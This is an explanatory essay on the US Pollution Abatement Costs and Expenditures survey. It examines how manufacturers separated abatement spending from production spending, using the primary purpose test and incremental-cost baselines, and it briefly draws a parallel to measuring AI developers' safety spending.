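# Separating pollution abatement spending from production spending in the US PACE survey, and the same problem in AI safety spending

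## What the PACE survey measured and why the split was hard

The Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey was the US government's most comprehensive source of data on what factories spend to control their own pollution. The Census Bureau ran it for most years from 1973 to 1994, and for 1999 and 2005. Abatement means treating, capturing, recycling or disposing of pollution from a plant's own production, or preventing that pollution.

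Some abatement spending is easy to identify. A plant that fits a filter to its chimney gets a bill for the filter. But a plant can also pollute less by changing how it makes its product, and then the same money pays for both cleaner air and a production line. Somebody has to estimate how much of it went to the environment. Adding up an AI developer's safety spending poses a similar problem, because part of the safety work is also part of making the model useful.

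### Who answered, and what they reported

For the 2005 survey, the Census Bureau sampled about 20,000 plants with 20 or more employees, from every manufacturing industry except apparel. Larger plants were more likely to be selected. Reporting was by plant, so a company with several factories reported separately for each one in the sample. A plant left out anything its head office had spent on its behalf unless the head office had billed it.

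Title 13 of the US Code, the law behind the Census Bureau's surveys, required plants to respond, and about three quarters of those in the sample did. The law also made their responses confidential. According to the Census Bureau's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures Survey* page in 2007, only people sworn to secrecy could see a plant's form, and they could use it only for statistics. Even the copy in the plant's own files was immune from legal process. That protection presumably mattered to plant managers reporting pollution costs on a form that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had paid for.

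When the Census Bureau sought permission for the new survey in March 2005, it expected each plant to need five hours to complete the form. By the time it printed the instructions, it had raised its estimate to eight hours.

Plants reported two main amounts. Capital expenditure was one-time spending during the year on equipment and structures. Operating costs were the yearly costs of labor, energy, materials, contractors and depreciation. Plants divided each amount by medium (air, water or solid waste) and by activity (treatment, recycling, disposal or prevention). They reported permits, site cleanup and money recovered through abatement separately.

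All of these were out-of-pocket costs, so if a pollution control slowed a production line, the survey did not count the lost output. Plants also did not separate spending required by regulation from voluntary spending. Iovanna, Maguire and McGartland (2003), in *The Pace of PACE at the Environmental Protection Agency*, explain that EPA would have liked a breakdown by regulatory program, or even by statute, but plants did not keep the records needed to produce one.

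### What the figures were for

EPA was the largest user. Executive Order 12866 requires federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, and EPA used PACE figures at least to check the engineering studies behind those estimates. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 require EPA to report to Congress on the costs and benefits of air pollution rules. EPA took manufacturers' spending from PACE for the first report, which covered 1970 to 1990. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must also report to Congress on the costs and benefits of regulation, and Iovanna and colleagues call the PACE data the "cornerstone" of the environmental costs in those reports.

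Economists outside EPA also used the survey. For their studies of productivity, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, wanted to know how much of industry's investment went into abatement. A scrubber adds to a plant's capital without adding to its output, so a productivity figure that includes scrubbers as productive capital can mislead. Academic researchers used the data to study how environmental costs affect firms. Iovanna and colleagues doubted that any private body would take on such an expensive survey, and treated the data as a public good that government has to supply.

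Most of these purposes require knowing the cost of environmental protection by itself. If plants split their spending wrongly, the error carries over into official estimates of what regulation costs.

### Two cancellations and a redesign

The Census Bureau ran the survey every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, then dropped it for budgetary reasons. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also stopped producing its broader yearly estimate, which covered households and government as well as business. The last estimate was $122 billion for 1994, or about 1.76 percent of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* (1997).

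EPA still needed the data, so in 1998 it agreed to pay the Census Bureau to bring the survey back. Plants received a heavily revised form in the fall of 2000, asking about 1999. OMB, which has to approve federal questionnaires, approved this one for only one year. Becker and Shadbegian (2007), in *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*, attribute the short approval to doubts many economists had voiced over the years about whether plants could report meaningful abatement costs. The results did not help much, because the new form used different definitions and users could not easily compare 1999 with earlier years.

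In late 2003 EPA started again. It brought in economists, engineers and survey specialists, went back to something close to the 1994 definitions, and tested the draft on real plants in 2005. *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, EPA's page on the survey, describes this as the first extensive evaluation of PACE, after more than 20 years of data collection. The Census Bureau sent out the finished form in 2006, for spending in 2005, and published the results in April 2008.

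The last PACE survey was for 2005, according to the Census Bureau's *Pollution Abatement Costs & Expenditures Survey* page. EPA last updated its own page in February 2025, but the passage on future surveys is plainly much older, since in it EPA reports no effort under way and expects the next round "no sooner than 2009". EPA's *About the Office of Policy and Regulatory Management*, revised in May 2026, lists the duties and websites of the office's economics division, and neither PACE nor a successor is among them. The survey still has an entry in a federal catalogue of restricted data, the National Science Foundation's *Survey of Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, but the entry links back to the 2005 page. None of this is a formal notice of termination, so "dormant" is probably a better word than "abolished".

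There is no official replacement either. The nearest thing is a pilot by Fixler, Hass and colleagues (2023), most of them at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Accounting for Environmental Activity*. They estimated that the US produced $725 billion of environmental goods and services in 2019, about 1.9 percent of the economy's gross output, but they warn that their estimates "are not official statistics". They counted what the economy produces for environmental ends, including solar and nuclear power, sewage treatment and environmental consulting, whereas PACE recorded what individual plants, such as paper mills and refineries, spent on controlling their own pollution. A mill that redesigned its process to pollute less would have reported the extra cost in PACE, but much of that cost would probably not appear in an account of environmental products. Regular publication of such an account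 was still only a proposal in April 2024, according to the White House's *A Successful Inaugural Year for Natural Capital Accounting in the United States* (2024). As of December 2026, the newest PACE figures describe spending from 21 years ago.

### The 2005 totals

US manufacturers reported $5.9 billion of capital expenditure and $20.7 billion of operating costs for pollution abatement in 2005. *New report on pollution reduction costs of U.S. manufacturers* (2008), the official announcement as carried by WaterWorld, put these at less than 5 percent of the sector's new capital spending and less than 1 percent of its revenue. Based on Census Bureau tables, capital expenditure on abatement was 4.6 percent of the $128.3 billion that manufacturers invested that year, and operating costs were 0.44 percent of the $4.7 trillion of goods they shipped.

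Both amounts had fallen since 1994. EPA puts the 1994 figures, in 2005 dollars, at $10.0 billion for capital expenditure and $24.7 billion for operating costs.

Industries varied widely around the averages. Makers of petroleum and coal products, mostly refiners, put almost 16 percent of their new capital spending into abatement, while machinery makers put in less than 1 percent. Petroleum and chemicals together accounted for just over half of all capital spending on abatement.

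| Activity | Capital expenditure, 2005 | Operating costs, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and capture | $3,113 million (53%) | $10,763 million (52%) |
| Prevention | $2,104 million (36%) | $3,599 million (17%) |
| Recycling | $373 million (6%) | $1,748 million (8%) |
| Disposal | $318 million (5%) | $4,567 million (22%) |
| All abatement | $5,908 million | $20,678 million |

The prevention row is where most of the difficulty lies.

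### One purpose or two

An end-of-pipe control is equipment that deals with pollution after the production process has generated it. The Census Bureau's 2005 instructions describe a plant that installs an electrostatic precipitator to cut the dust from a production unit. The precipitator gives the dust in the exhaust stream an electric charge and collects it on plates. The plant has no other use for the device, and it doesn't change the product, so its entire price counts as abatement, along with the cost of the fans, ductwork and installation. Whoever fills in the form can copy the price from the invoice. The running costs can take more work, since few plants meter a precipitator's electricity separately, but that electricity is clearly used for abatement.

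An integrated process change alters production itself so that it generates less pollution. In another example from the same instructions, a plant that discharges chemicals in its waste water installs a closed-cycle system that recovers the chemicals and feeds them back into production. The plant then pollutes less and also buys fewer chemicals. The Census Bureau told plants in this position to report "the pollution abatement portion" of the capital expenditure.

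That portion is hard to find because the system is a joint cost, meaning one outlay that buys two things. Suppose the system costs $3 million (an illustrative figure). The invoice would be the same whether the manager bought the system to protect the river, to cut the chemical bill or both, so it is consistent with any abatement share from zero to the full $3 million. More careful bookkeeping won't narrow the range, because the share depends on what the plant would have bought if nobody had cared about the river, and the books don't record that.

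Iovanna and colleagues describe the same contrast using two terms from earlier research, "visible" and "hidden" costs. End-of-pipe equipment has visible costs, which often have their own line in the ledger and which staff remember even when there is no separate line. The abatement share of an integrated change is hidden among materials or general operating expenses. They cite interviews by the accounting researchers Satish Joshi, Ranjani Krishnan and Lester Lave, in which plant managers confirmed that they found it hard to separate the environmental part of a production change from the rest.

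The problem also seems to have grown over the life of the survey. In the 1970s a plant that had to clean up would typically add a device at the end of the process, and a survey built around such devices could work tolerably well. By 2003 Iovanna and colleagues saw prevention overtaking that approach. Becker and Shadbegian found some support for this when they compared the trial returns for 2004 with the published figures for 1994. In the industries with the largest abatement costs, treatment and disposal made up a smaller share of abatement capital in 2004. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the trial was never meant to produce national estimates and a change in how plants filled in the form could have produced a similar result.

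It is hard to know how much of the 2005 total was joint cost. Prevention made up 36 percent of abatement capital, and 45 percent among makers of petroleum and coal products, but those shares are only a rough guide. Prevention includes some single-purpose items, such as leak monitors, for which the invoice shows the abatement cost as well as it does for a precipitator. The shares also include only the process changes that plants recognized as abatement and reported.

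Respondents can err in either direction. A plant that switches to a cleaner but more expensive fuel may not think of the extra fuel cost as abatement, so the reported total is too low. Another plant may replace a worn-out production line with a modern one because it is cheaper to run, and the new line happens to pollute less. The abatement cost is then zero, or perhaps negative once the savings are counted, but Iovanna and colleagues warn that a respondent could see the drop in emissions and report the price of the whole line as abatement.

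## Deciding whether an expenditure counts as abatement

Before estimating how much of a new production line's cost was abatement, a plant had to decide whether to report the line at all. In its *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006), the Census Bureau told plants to report only spending whose primary purpose was pollution abatement. If an investment would have raised profits or efficiency without any environmental considerations, the plant had to leave it out, even if it also cut pollution.

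This test depends on why a plant spent the money, not on what happened to its emissions. For example, a plant installs a thermal oxidizer, a type of furnace, to burn off fumes, so the oxidizer's fuel counts as an abatement cost. A boiler can burn off fumes too, but if the plant runs it mainly to make steam for production, none of its fuel counts. Abatement spending counts even if no law requires it.

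### What plants had to leave out

The PACE survey excluded recycling done for profit. For example, a plant might buy a baler to bundle its waste cardboard and sell the bundles to a recycler. If the plant does this for environmental reasons and could not expect a profit, it reports the baler as abatement and enters the sales revenue separately as money recovered. If the recycling would pay for itself, the plant reports neither the baler nor the revenue.

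Plants reported cleaner inputs in a similar way. A plant that switched from oil-based to water-based solvents and paid more for them reported the extra cost. If the water-based solvents cost less, the plant reported nothing, although pollution might have fallen just as much. Plants also left out new machines that used less electricity, even though a local power station might pollute less as a result.

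The survey also excluded spending on worker health and safety, habitat protection, aesthetics and employee comfort. The safety exclusion can be hard to apply because the same fan can protect both the workers inside and the neighbors outside. Gallaher, Murray and colleagues (2006), in *Redesign of the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey*, describe this problem at some of the 18 plants that volunteered to test the new form. RTI International, the research organization EPA brought in for the redesign, sent an engineer and an economist to each plant. Staff at some plants said they would remove dust and fumes for their workers' sake even without a baghouse, a set of fabric filters that catches dust. Where the baghouse stands hundreds of feet away, one set of motors draws air out of the building to protect workers, and another pulls it through the filters, which counts as abatement.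 In smaller plants, a single motor does both jobs, and some of those plants reported all of their air-handling energy while others reported none.

The survey also excluded research and development, including laboratories, researchers' salaries and research services bought from contractors, as well as any abatement work at headquarters that the company had not billed to the plant. These exclusions have little to do with the purpose of the spending, since a laboratory may work only on developing a cleaner process. Gallaher and colleagues say the headquarters rule exists because the survey collected costs plant by plant, and they give research as an example of a cost that companies bear centrally. They treat corporate research as reportable when headquarters bills the plant for it, but the 2005 guidelines exclude research without making that exception. A plant billed for research by its head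 office could reasonably have reported the cost or left it out. If a company paid for the research centrally and did not bill a plant, the survey did not capture the cost of developing the cleaner process.

### Why low-sulfur gasoline got its own line

In the survey, product redesign meant changing a product so that customers pollute less when they use it. PACE covered only pollution from the plant's own production, so it excluded the cost of these changes even when their purpose was clearly environmental. For example, it excluded a refinery's cost of removing sulfur from gasoline, which reduces car emissions but leaves the refinery's own emissions unchanged. It also excluded a paint maker's cost of replacing oil-based paint with latex. A redesign that reduced pollution at the plant itself counted as prevention.

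The form still had a separate line for product redesign, which the petroleum industry had requested. One refinery in the trial reported more than $100 million of redesign costs for 2004, while all 18 plants together reported about $95 million of operating costs for abatement. Becker and Shadbegian examined returns from the larger mandatory pilot and found that few plants outside refining had redesign costs, which was a reason to drop the question. But they also saw a risk that without it, refiners would report these costs as ordinary abatement. The Census Bureau therefore kept the line but did not tabulate or publish the answers. Its representative noted that other surveys also included questions mainly to improve the answers to neighboring ones.

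This tradeoff seems worthwhile. If a refinery had reported $100 million of redesign costs as abatement capital in 2005, that one mistake would have added about 1.7 percent to the national total.

### Excluded as a whole, reportable in part

The guidelines exclude investments with another main purpose, but immediately add that plants should report "any portion" of an investment that they could specifically identify as pollution abatement. Taken literally, this nearly cancels the exclusion. Suppose a company buys a $10 million production line to cut its costs, and the line comes with a $1 million scrubber. The primary purpose test would exclude the whole line, including the scrubber, which the plant should report under the qualification.

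The most sensible reading is probably that plants should apply the test to each part of a project that has its own purpose. The scrubber then counts and the rest of the line doesn't, without contradiction. This works because the production line would still be a production line without the scrubber. It doesn't help with the closed-cycle system that recovers chemicals from waste water, because the same pipes and tanks protect the river and save on chemicals. A manager who thinks the company bought that system mainly for the savings could follow the purpose test and report zero. Another manager who agrees could follow the qualification and try to estimate a share.

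Elsewhere the Census Bureau asked for the abatement portion of process improvements, such as better energy efficiency, that were "intended for environmental protection". This instruction refers to both a share of the spending and the intention behind it, and it isn't clear which determines what counts as abatement.

The sentence about reporting any identifiable portion was a late addition. The guidelines for the 2005 pilot contain the exclusion in almost the same words and an instruction to report the extra cost of abatement, but not this sentence. Becker and Shadbegian, who helped revise the instructions after the pilot, describe "primary purpose" as a particularly difficult concept for respondents. They also suspected that plants in the pilot had left costs out. They don't discuss the added sentence, but it was presumably meant to address these problems, since it brings in costs that a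 strict reader of the purpose test would exclude.

### Spray guns, compactors and decisions made elsewhere

Staff at most plants told the visiting teams that they understood the difference between spending for profit and spending on abatement, but they had more trouble applying it to their own purchases.

One manufacturer had recently upgraded the spray guns it used for coating. More accurate guns waste less coating, which saves money and lowers emissions of volatile organic compounds, the solvent vapors that contribute to smog. The plant didn't know which benefit had been the reason for the upgrade, so it didn't know whether to report the cost. Reporting only a portion of the cost doesn't solve this, because no part of a spray gun serves only to reduce vapors. Gallaher and colleagues list a request from the visits for examples of process equipment that counts as abatement, such as improved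 spray guns. The 2005 guidelines don't include a spray gun example.

Several plants ran trash compactors to save money, since they paid for disposal by volume rather than weight. The compactors saved more than they cost, but Gallaher and colleagues concluded that they were abatement because the plants would not have run them without environmental rules requiring safe disposal.

That is probably the right answer under the wording of the test, which is about what would be profitable without environmental considerations. But it makes the test much more demanding, because a manager has to imagine both that the plant has no environmental concerns and that disposal fees don't reflect environmental rules. Even then, a hauler would charge something to take away a truckload of trash, so a compactor might still save some money. A plant manager would probably struggle to work out whether it saved enough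 to be profitable.

Ordinary scrap caused similar confusion. Some plants left out its disposal costs because the disposal didn't seem environmentally motivated, and the visitors had to explain that the alternative was to dump it. One company left out all its disposal costs because the waste wasn't hazardous. Including them would have more than doubled its reported operating costs.

At other plants, the person completing the form hadn't made the investment decision, because companies typically made those decisions at headquarters. When a project both saved money and cut emissions, the plant's staff sometimes couldn't tell which reason had mattered. The visitors tried rephrasing the test, asking whether the company would have done the project anyway if there were no environmental concerns. A few plants needed several explanations of what counted as prevention. Everyone eventually understood,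 according to Gallaher and colleagues, but some still lacked the information to answer.

### The quiz

The trial form ended with a quiz in which respondents classified each of three made-up projects as treatment, prevention or spending to leave out of the survey.

| Project in the quiz | Correct answer | Share answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New clarifier for a plant's waste water | Treatment | 92% |
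| Boilers refitted to burn cleaner fuel under a new regulation | Prevention | 88% |
| Unit that captures hazardous waste, bought to raise profits | Leave out | 82% |

Gallaher and colleagues report an overall score of 88 percent in one passage and about 80 percent in another. They took the 88 percent as a sign that respondents had a basic understanding of the definitions. The trial had only 18 plants, so a score of 82 percent on a question means that about three plants got it wrong.

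The quiz was easier than the real task. The clarifier, a tank that separates solids from waste water, was almost identical to an example in the respondents' guidelines. The boiler question included the fact that the plant would not have changed fuel without the regulation. The capture unit cost $10,000 and would bring in $5,000 a year for ten years, and its primary purpose, given in the question, was to increase profitability. Respondents only had to match a stated motive to the right box, and about three still missed it, perhaps because capturing hazardous waste sounds like abatement. The quiz didn't test whether respondents could work out the motive themselves, as the plant with the spray guns had to.

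The capture unit and the compactors both deal with waste and pay for themselves, but only the compactors count as abatement. The difference is that the capture unit makes money from selling recovered material, while the compactors save on fees that exist largely because of environmental rules. A respondent who understood the quiz answer could easily exclude a compactor by the same logic.

### Why the form didn't ask what was voluntary

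The designers considered asking plants what share of their abatement was voluntary, which would have helped EPA separate the cost of regulation from other abatement spending. The expert panel advising on the redesign decided against the question. Its members pointed out that no other question on the form covered motivation. They also noted that companies often abate voluntarily to gain a competitive position or get ahead of future rules, and thought this spending would be hard to separate from voluntary spending for profit.

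The point about future rules is a good one, since "voluntary" doesn't describe a company's decision very well if it installs a scrubber two years before it expects a regulation to require one. The claim that motivation was not otherwise part of the form is less convincing. No question used the word, but the primary purpose test required plants to judge their own motives before they could enter any figure. If it is too hard to tell voluntary abatement from voluntary spending for profit, then plants could not reliably apply the test to voluntary projects, yet the total included those projects anyway.

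### Is purpose the right test?

The main argument for it is that it keeps ordinary modernization out of the abatement total. If US manufacturers had also reported just one-twentieth of their other capital spending in 2005 as abatement, the abatement figure would have roughly doubled.

Critics reply that the test excludes real abatement. It does, but this matters more in some cases than in others. When a plant switches to a cleaner input that is also cheaper, the survey misses a reduction in pollution but no added cost, and PACE was a survey of costs. The exclusion matters more for mixed projects. Suppose a company buys a $5 million line mainly to raise output, and $500,000 of that pays for a cleaner version (again, illustrative figures). A strict purpose test excludes the whole line, including the $500,000 of environmental spending.

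Gallaher and colleagues report that some researchers think PACE understates costs for this reason, especially for prevention. Others think it overstates them, because projects that pass the test can also make production more efficient. PACE could understate costs at some plants and overstate them at others.

The United Nations' 2012 environmental accounting standard classifies activities by primary purpose. A note on revising the standard (United Nations, 2025) proposes extending the accounts beyond activities whose primary purpose is environmental, to make them more complete.

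The other objection is that nobody outside the company can observe a purpose. An engineer can check the price of a baghouse against a cost manual, but not the reason somebody bought it. Accounting records provide some evidence, because many of the plants' systems gave each capital project a code for its purpose, such as environmental, maintenance or quality. That helps with a scrubber, but a single code for the spray guns would hide the fact that they served more than one purpose. Two companies could buy the same guns for the same price and follow the instructions in good faith, yet one could report the full amount and the other nothing.

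Purpose seems a reasonable test for excluding ordinary investment, but it works poorly for measuring a project that has two purposes. The visitors' question, whether the company would have done the same thing anyway, is more promising because a manager who may not know headquarters' reasons might still have a supplier's quote for the standard model.

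## Setting a baseline for an integrated process change

A plant with a supplier's quote for the standard model can subtract that price from what it paid for the cleaner one. The result is the incremental cost, which is what the Census Bureau wanted plants to report:

incremental cost = actual spending − baseline spending

The baseline is what the plant would have spent without environmental concerns. For a scrubber, the baseline is zero, so the whole price is incremental. For an integrated process change, the plant has to estimate the baseline, because it is the cost of a purchase the plant never made.

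The earliest surveys already instructed plants to subtract "what you would have spent," according to Becker and Shadbegian's *A Change of PACE* (2004). The instructions for the U.S. Census Bureau's *1983 Survey of Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures* defined the baseline as the cost of "comparable plant and equipment" without air pollution abatement features. They also warned that a plant's financial and engineering staff might have to work on the answers together. That makes sense for a baseline, since an accountant has the invoice for the machine the plant bought, but an engineer is more likely to know which machine it would have bought instead.

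### The official examples

The Census Bureau's 2005 guidelines contain one worked example of incremental capital expenditure. A plant upgrades a rotary dryer and spends $8 million on equipment for the dryer's exhaust:

- $1.8 million for a multiclone, a group of small chambers that spin solid particles out of the air
- $5.2 million for an electrostatic precipitator
- $1.0 million for an emissions stack

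The plant installs the precipitator and the stack to meet state and federal air standards. The multiclone also cleans the exhaust, but it mainly separates the dried material from the air, and the dryer would need it even without environmental rules. The baseline is therefore $1.8 million, and the plant reports $6.2 million in abatement spending.

The $6.2 million figure may be slightly too high, because a dryer would need some sort of vent even without environmental rules. The plant could subtract the cost of that vent from the cost of the stack.

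The example is of limited help because each of the three devices has its own price. The plant only has to decide which of them it would have bought anyway, not estimate the price of a dirtier version of the same machine. The Census Bureau also classes this upgrade as treatment and capture, not prevention. The guidelines describe several integrated process changes but give no worked capital figures for any of them, although plants most needed an example for these projects.

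The examples for operating costs are closer to the real problem. In one, a plant spends $100,000 a year on labor and $10,000 on solvents. It switches from oil-based to water-based solvents for environmental reasons, and its costs rise to $125,000 for labor and $15,000 for solvents. It reports the $30,000 difference. A plant that compared only the prices of the two solvents would have missed the $25,000 increase in labor costs.

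Here the baseline comes from the plant's own books, because the plant has run the process both ways. The previous year's spending works as the baseline only if nothing else has changed. Suppose the plant also raised its output by 10 percent that year, and that labor and solvent costs rise in proportion to output. With the old solvents, its spending would have risen from $110,000 to $121,000. With the new ones it spent $140,000, so the switch cost $19,000. A manager who subtracted the previous year's spending from the new total would report $30,000.

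In the other example, a plant burns 1,000 tons of coal a year and pays $30 a ton for low-sulfur coal when it could have bought higher-sulfur coal for $20. It reports the $10,000 difference. This baseline is about as easy to set as any, since the plant can look up both prices on the same day.

Setting a baseline can be hard even for a change of coal. *PACE Survey* (Ross, Gallaher and colleagues, 2004) describes how US power companies switched coals when they had to cut their sulfur dioxide emissions. Shipments of subbituminous coal, the main low-sulfur type, rose by 67 percent between 1990 and 2000. This coal was cheap compared with the coal it replaced, so subtracting one price from the other would give no extra cost, or even a saving. The switch also affected how efficiently the power stations generated electricity, which a comparison of coal prices leaves out. Scrubbers similarly reduce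 a boiler's maximum output and increase the fuel it needs, and a plant has to decide whether to estimate that extra fuel as well.

### A purchase reported whole

One of the 2005 examples seems to use two different baselines. In it, a plant installs a new technology mainly to release less air pollution per ton of product. The technology needs more electricity and staff time than the conventional kind. The Census Bureau told plants in this position to report the full cost of buying and installing the technology, but only the additional cost of running it.

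If the conventional technology is the baseline for the electricity bill, why isn't it the baseline for the purchase?

The example is consistent if the plant already had conventional equipment in good working order and replaced it only to reduce pollution. Without environmental concerns it would have bought nothing that year, so the entire purchase is incremental. It would also have kept paying to run the old equipment, so only the increase in running costs is incremental.

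But plants often buy cleaner equipment when the old equipment has worn out. They would have had to buy something anyway, so only the difference in price is incremental. The example doesn't include the condition of the old equipment, so a plant replacing a worn-out unit could follow it and report far too much. If the old unit had a few years left, the incremental cost is somewhere between the price difference and the full price, because the plant bought earlier than it otherwise would have. The guidelines give no method for that case.

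### The fallback for projects that plants couldn't split

By the early 1990s, many plants were struggling to separate their abatement investment from their production investment. *Evaluation and Use of the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures Survey Micro Data* (Streitwieser 1995) attributes respondents' difficulty to manufacturers increasingly building abatement into production equipment instead of adding it afterward.

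In 1992 the Census Bureau added a fallback for process changes whose cost a plant could not split between abatement and production. If the project's primary purpose was environmental protection, the plant reported the whole cost and noted this in the remarks section of the form. Otherwise it reported nothing. Under the fallback, the instructions explicitly excluded projects meant to improve production, even if they contained abatement features required by law.

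A manager could apply the fallback without finding a price for a machine the plant never bought, and Becker and Shadbegian credit it with being relatively explicit, though they don't endorse the concept behind it. However, it replaces an uncertain estimate with one of two figures that are both usually wrong. The warning about legal requirements shows this problem especially clearly, because EPA wanted to know about the cost of features that a plant adds only to comply with the law.

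The errors would cancel out across many plants only if the right proportion of plants decided that their main purpose was environmental, and there is no reason to expect that. Suppose six plants each buy a $12 million line that includes $2 million of abatement features, and none can separate the $2 million. The correct abatement total is $12 million. If one plant decides that its main purpose was environmental and the other five decide that theirs was production, the reported total is also $12 million. If three plants choose the environmental answer, the total is $36 million, and if none do, it is zero.

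In its report on 1994, the Census Bureau told users that calls and interviews with respondents had shown that the incremental cost was difficult to estimate "in many instances", and that the net effect on the figures was not known. The report did not include a count of the projects for which plants had reported the whole cost.

Oil refineries were probably the most important case. The Clean Air Act required cleaner fuels, and the equipment that produced them usually reduced pollution at the refinery too. The Census Bureau concluded that it was generally impossible to separate the cost of making cleaner fuel from the cost of reducing refinery pollution, so the industry's air pollution figures included both. Makers of petroleum and coal products reported $426 million of capital expenditure on air pollution in 1990 and $1,982 million in 1994. The 1994 figure was 46 percent of the total for all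 manufacturers.

The fallback is missing from the 2005 guidelines.

### One production line under every rule

An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects the amount counted as abatement spending. A plant needs a new production line. A conventional line costs $10 million, and a cleaner one with the same output costs $12 million. The cleaner line has no separate filter or scrubber because the process itself generates less pollution. The plant buys the cleaner line for environmental reasons.

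A survey that counted only end-of-pipe controls would record nothing. Under the incremental cost rule, the plant subtracts $10 million from $12 million and reports $2 million.

If the plant can't get a price for the conventional line, it isn't obvious whether the 1992 fallback gives $12 million or zero. The plant needed a line to make its product, so the main purpose of the project was production, which points to zero. But it chose this particular line for environmental reasons, which points to $12 million. The 2005 example of a new technology, taken literally, also gives $12 million.

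Under the 1999 survey's instructions, an integrated process counted as pollution prevention only if the plant would have chosen a different process without environmental considerations. The cleaner line passes this test. But as Becker and Shadbegian point out, the instructions were not explicit about what the plant should then report, so a careful manager could have entered $2 million or $12 million.

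The choice also affects later years, because in 1994 and 2005 the Census Bureau counted depreciation as an operating cost. If the plant writes off the line evenly over ten years, an entry of $12 million adds $1.2 million a year to its reported operating costs, while an entry of $2 million adds $0.2 million.

Some plants probably never did the subtraction. Streitwieser compared the abatement capital that plants reported in PACE with the total capital spending they reported in other Census Bureau surveys. At about 6 percent of the plants reporting any abatement capital, the abatement figure was larger than the total, which should be impossible because an incremental cost is only part of what a plant spends. Some respondents said they had left abatement out of their total in the other survey, which would make the total too low without making the PACE figure wrong. Others said they reported all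 their abatement spending in PACE, despite the instruction to leave out spending for production and profit.

### When the cleaner line saves money

Now suppose the cleaner line wastes less material, which saves the plant $0.3 million a year for ten years. The savings add up to $3 million, more than the extra $2 million the line cost. But the plant pays the $2 million immediately and waits up to ten years for the savings, so the company has to discount them. With a discount rate of r, their present value in millions of dollars is:

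0.3 × [1 − (1 + r)^−10] / r

At a 10 percent discount rate, the savings are worth about $1.84 million, $0.16 million less than the extra cost of the cleaner line, so the company wouldn't choose that line for the savings alone. It would need an environmental reason, so the baseline is the conventional line and the plant reports the extra $2 million as capital expenditure. It reports the savings separately as a cost offset.

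Discounted at 5 percent, the savings are worth about $2.32 million, so the company would now buy the cleaner line even if it had no interest in the environment. The baseline is therefore the cleaner line, at $12 million, and the incremental cost is zero. The line also fails the primary purpose test, so none of its cost counts as abatement spending.

| Rule | Reported at a 10% discount rate | Reported at a 5% discount rate |
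|---|---|---|
| End-of-pipe controls only | $0 | $0 |
| 1983 wording | $2 million | $2 million |
| Incremental cost with the primary purpose test | $2 million | $0 |
| 1992 fallback | $12 million or $0 | $0 |
| 1999 wording | $2 million or $12 million | $0 |
| 2005 example of a new technology | $12 million | $0 |

Under the 1983 wording, the company reports $2 million at both rates, because the baseline is the price of comparable equipment without abatement features. That price is $10 million regardless of the savings the company expects. The Census Bureau didn't add the primary purpose test to its definition of abatement until 1992. A plant could therefore have bought the same line for the same commercial reasons in 1983 and 1994, and correctly reported $2 million in 1983 and nothing in 1994.

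Under the incremental cost rule, a small difference in cost can also produce a large difference in reported spending. The extra spending on the cleaner line breaks even at a discount rate of about 8.1 percent. A company that uses 8 percent would gain about $13,000 from choosing that line, so its plant reports nothing. A company that uses 9 percent would lose about $75,000, so its plant reports $2 million, far more than the company gives up for the environment.

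This happens partly because the survey measures spending instead of net cost. Recording the savings as an offset helps, since users of the data can subtract them later. But a single year's survey would include $2 million of capital expenditure and at most $0.3 million of savings, so users would also have to know how long the savings will last to calculate the net cost.

The person completing the form may not know the discount rate either, since companies typically chose their investments at headquarters. A respondent with only the two quotes would probably subtract one from the other and report $2 million, even if the company had bought the cleaner line purely to save money. On the production side, Ross and colleagues note that an accurate estimate takes extensive knowledge of the manufacturing process, if it is possible at all.

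### When nobody sells the dirtier machine

In the cases so far, the plant could at least have asked a supplier for the price of a conventional line. Becker and Shadbegian suggest this presumably became harder over the life of the survey, as equipment without abatement features became rarer.

Suppose every plant in the industry has to meet stricter emission limits, and suppliers stop making the $10 million line because nobody can use it. A plant that needs a new line now has only one option, which costs $12 million. How much of that should it report as abatement spending?

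Zero is a reasonable answer if the baseline means the cheapest line the plant could have bought, because there was no other model. But the baseline is supposed to describe a plant without environmental concerns. If no company had such concerns and no government had emission limits, suppliers would presumably still sell a dirtier and cheaper line. The normal price now includes the extra $2 million, but no supplier can quote a price for the cheaper line because nobody makes it anymore.

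The plant could use the last known price of the conventional line, but that price becomes less reliable every year. The plant would have to adjust it for inflation and guess how the old design would have developed. If suppliers had found ways to build conventional lines for $8 million, the true incremental cost would be $4 million. The cleaner line may also have become cheaper to build as suppliers sold more of them, and if it now costs no more than a conventional line would, the correct incremental cost is zero.

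In 1983 the Census Bureau told plants to leave out motor vehicles with pollution control devices, because it would estimate the cost of those devices "by other means". This seems sensible, since a plant that buys a truck doesn't know what its pollution controls cost, and a statistician can estimate that cost once and apply it to every similar truck. This is harder to do for production lines, which differ much more between plants.

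Ross and colleagues proposed something similar for industrial equipment. Plants would answer general questions about the technologies they used, and researchers would combine the answers with outside information on what those technologies cost. They also recommended separate forms or examples for each industry, because a sensible baseline for a power station would be little help to a paper mill. The 2005 form included a count of each plant's air pollution control devices. An outsider could use that count to help estimate the cost of a precipitator, but not the extra cost of a cleaner production line.

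### What happens to a long series

A disappearing baseline can distort comparisons over time even if every plant follows the instructions. Suppose ten plants each buy the $12 million line every year. While suppliers still sell the conventional line, the plants report a total of $20 million a year in abatement spending. Once the conventional line is gone, if the plants treat the only available line as their baseline, the total drops to zero, even though they still spend $120 million a year on their lines and emit just as little. Someone looking only at the totals could conclude that abatement had become free or that the government had relaxed its rules.

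If the plants instead used the 1992 fallback and called their projects environmental, the total would rise from $20 million to $120 million. So the same change in the market could make the series rise or fall.

Ross and colleagues note a finding that abatement capital costs had fallen relative to manufacturers' value added while regulations had generally become stricter. They suggest that plants may have underreported abatement investments because these had become harder to identify. This is plausible, but abatement equipment may instead have become cheaper, or plants may have already bought the most expensive equipment and still been using it.

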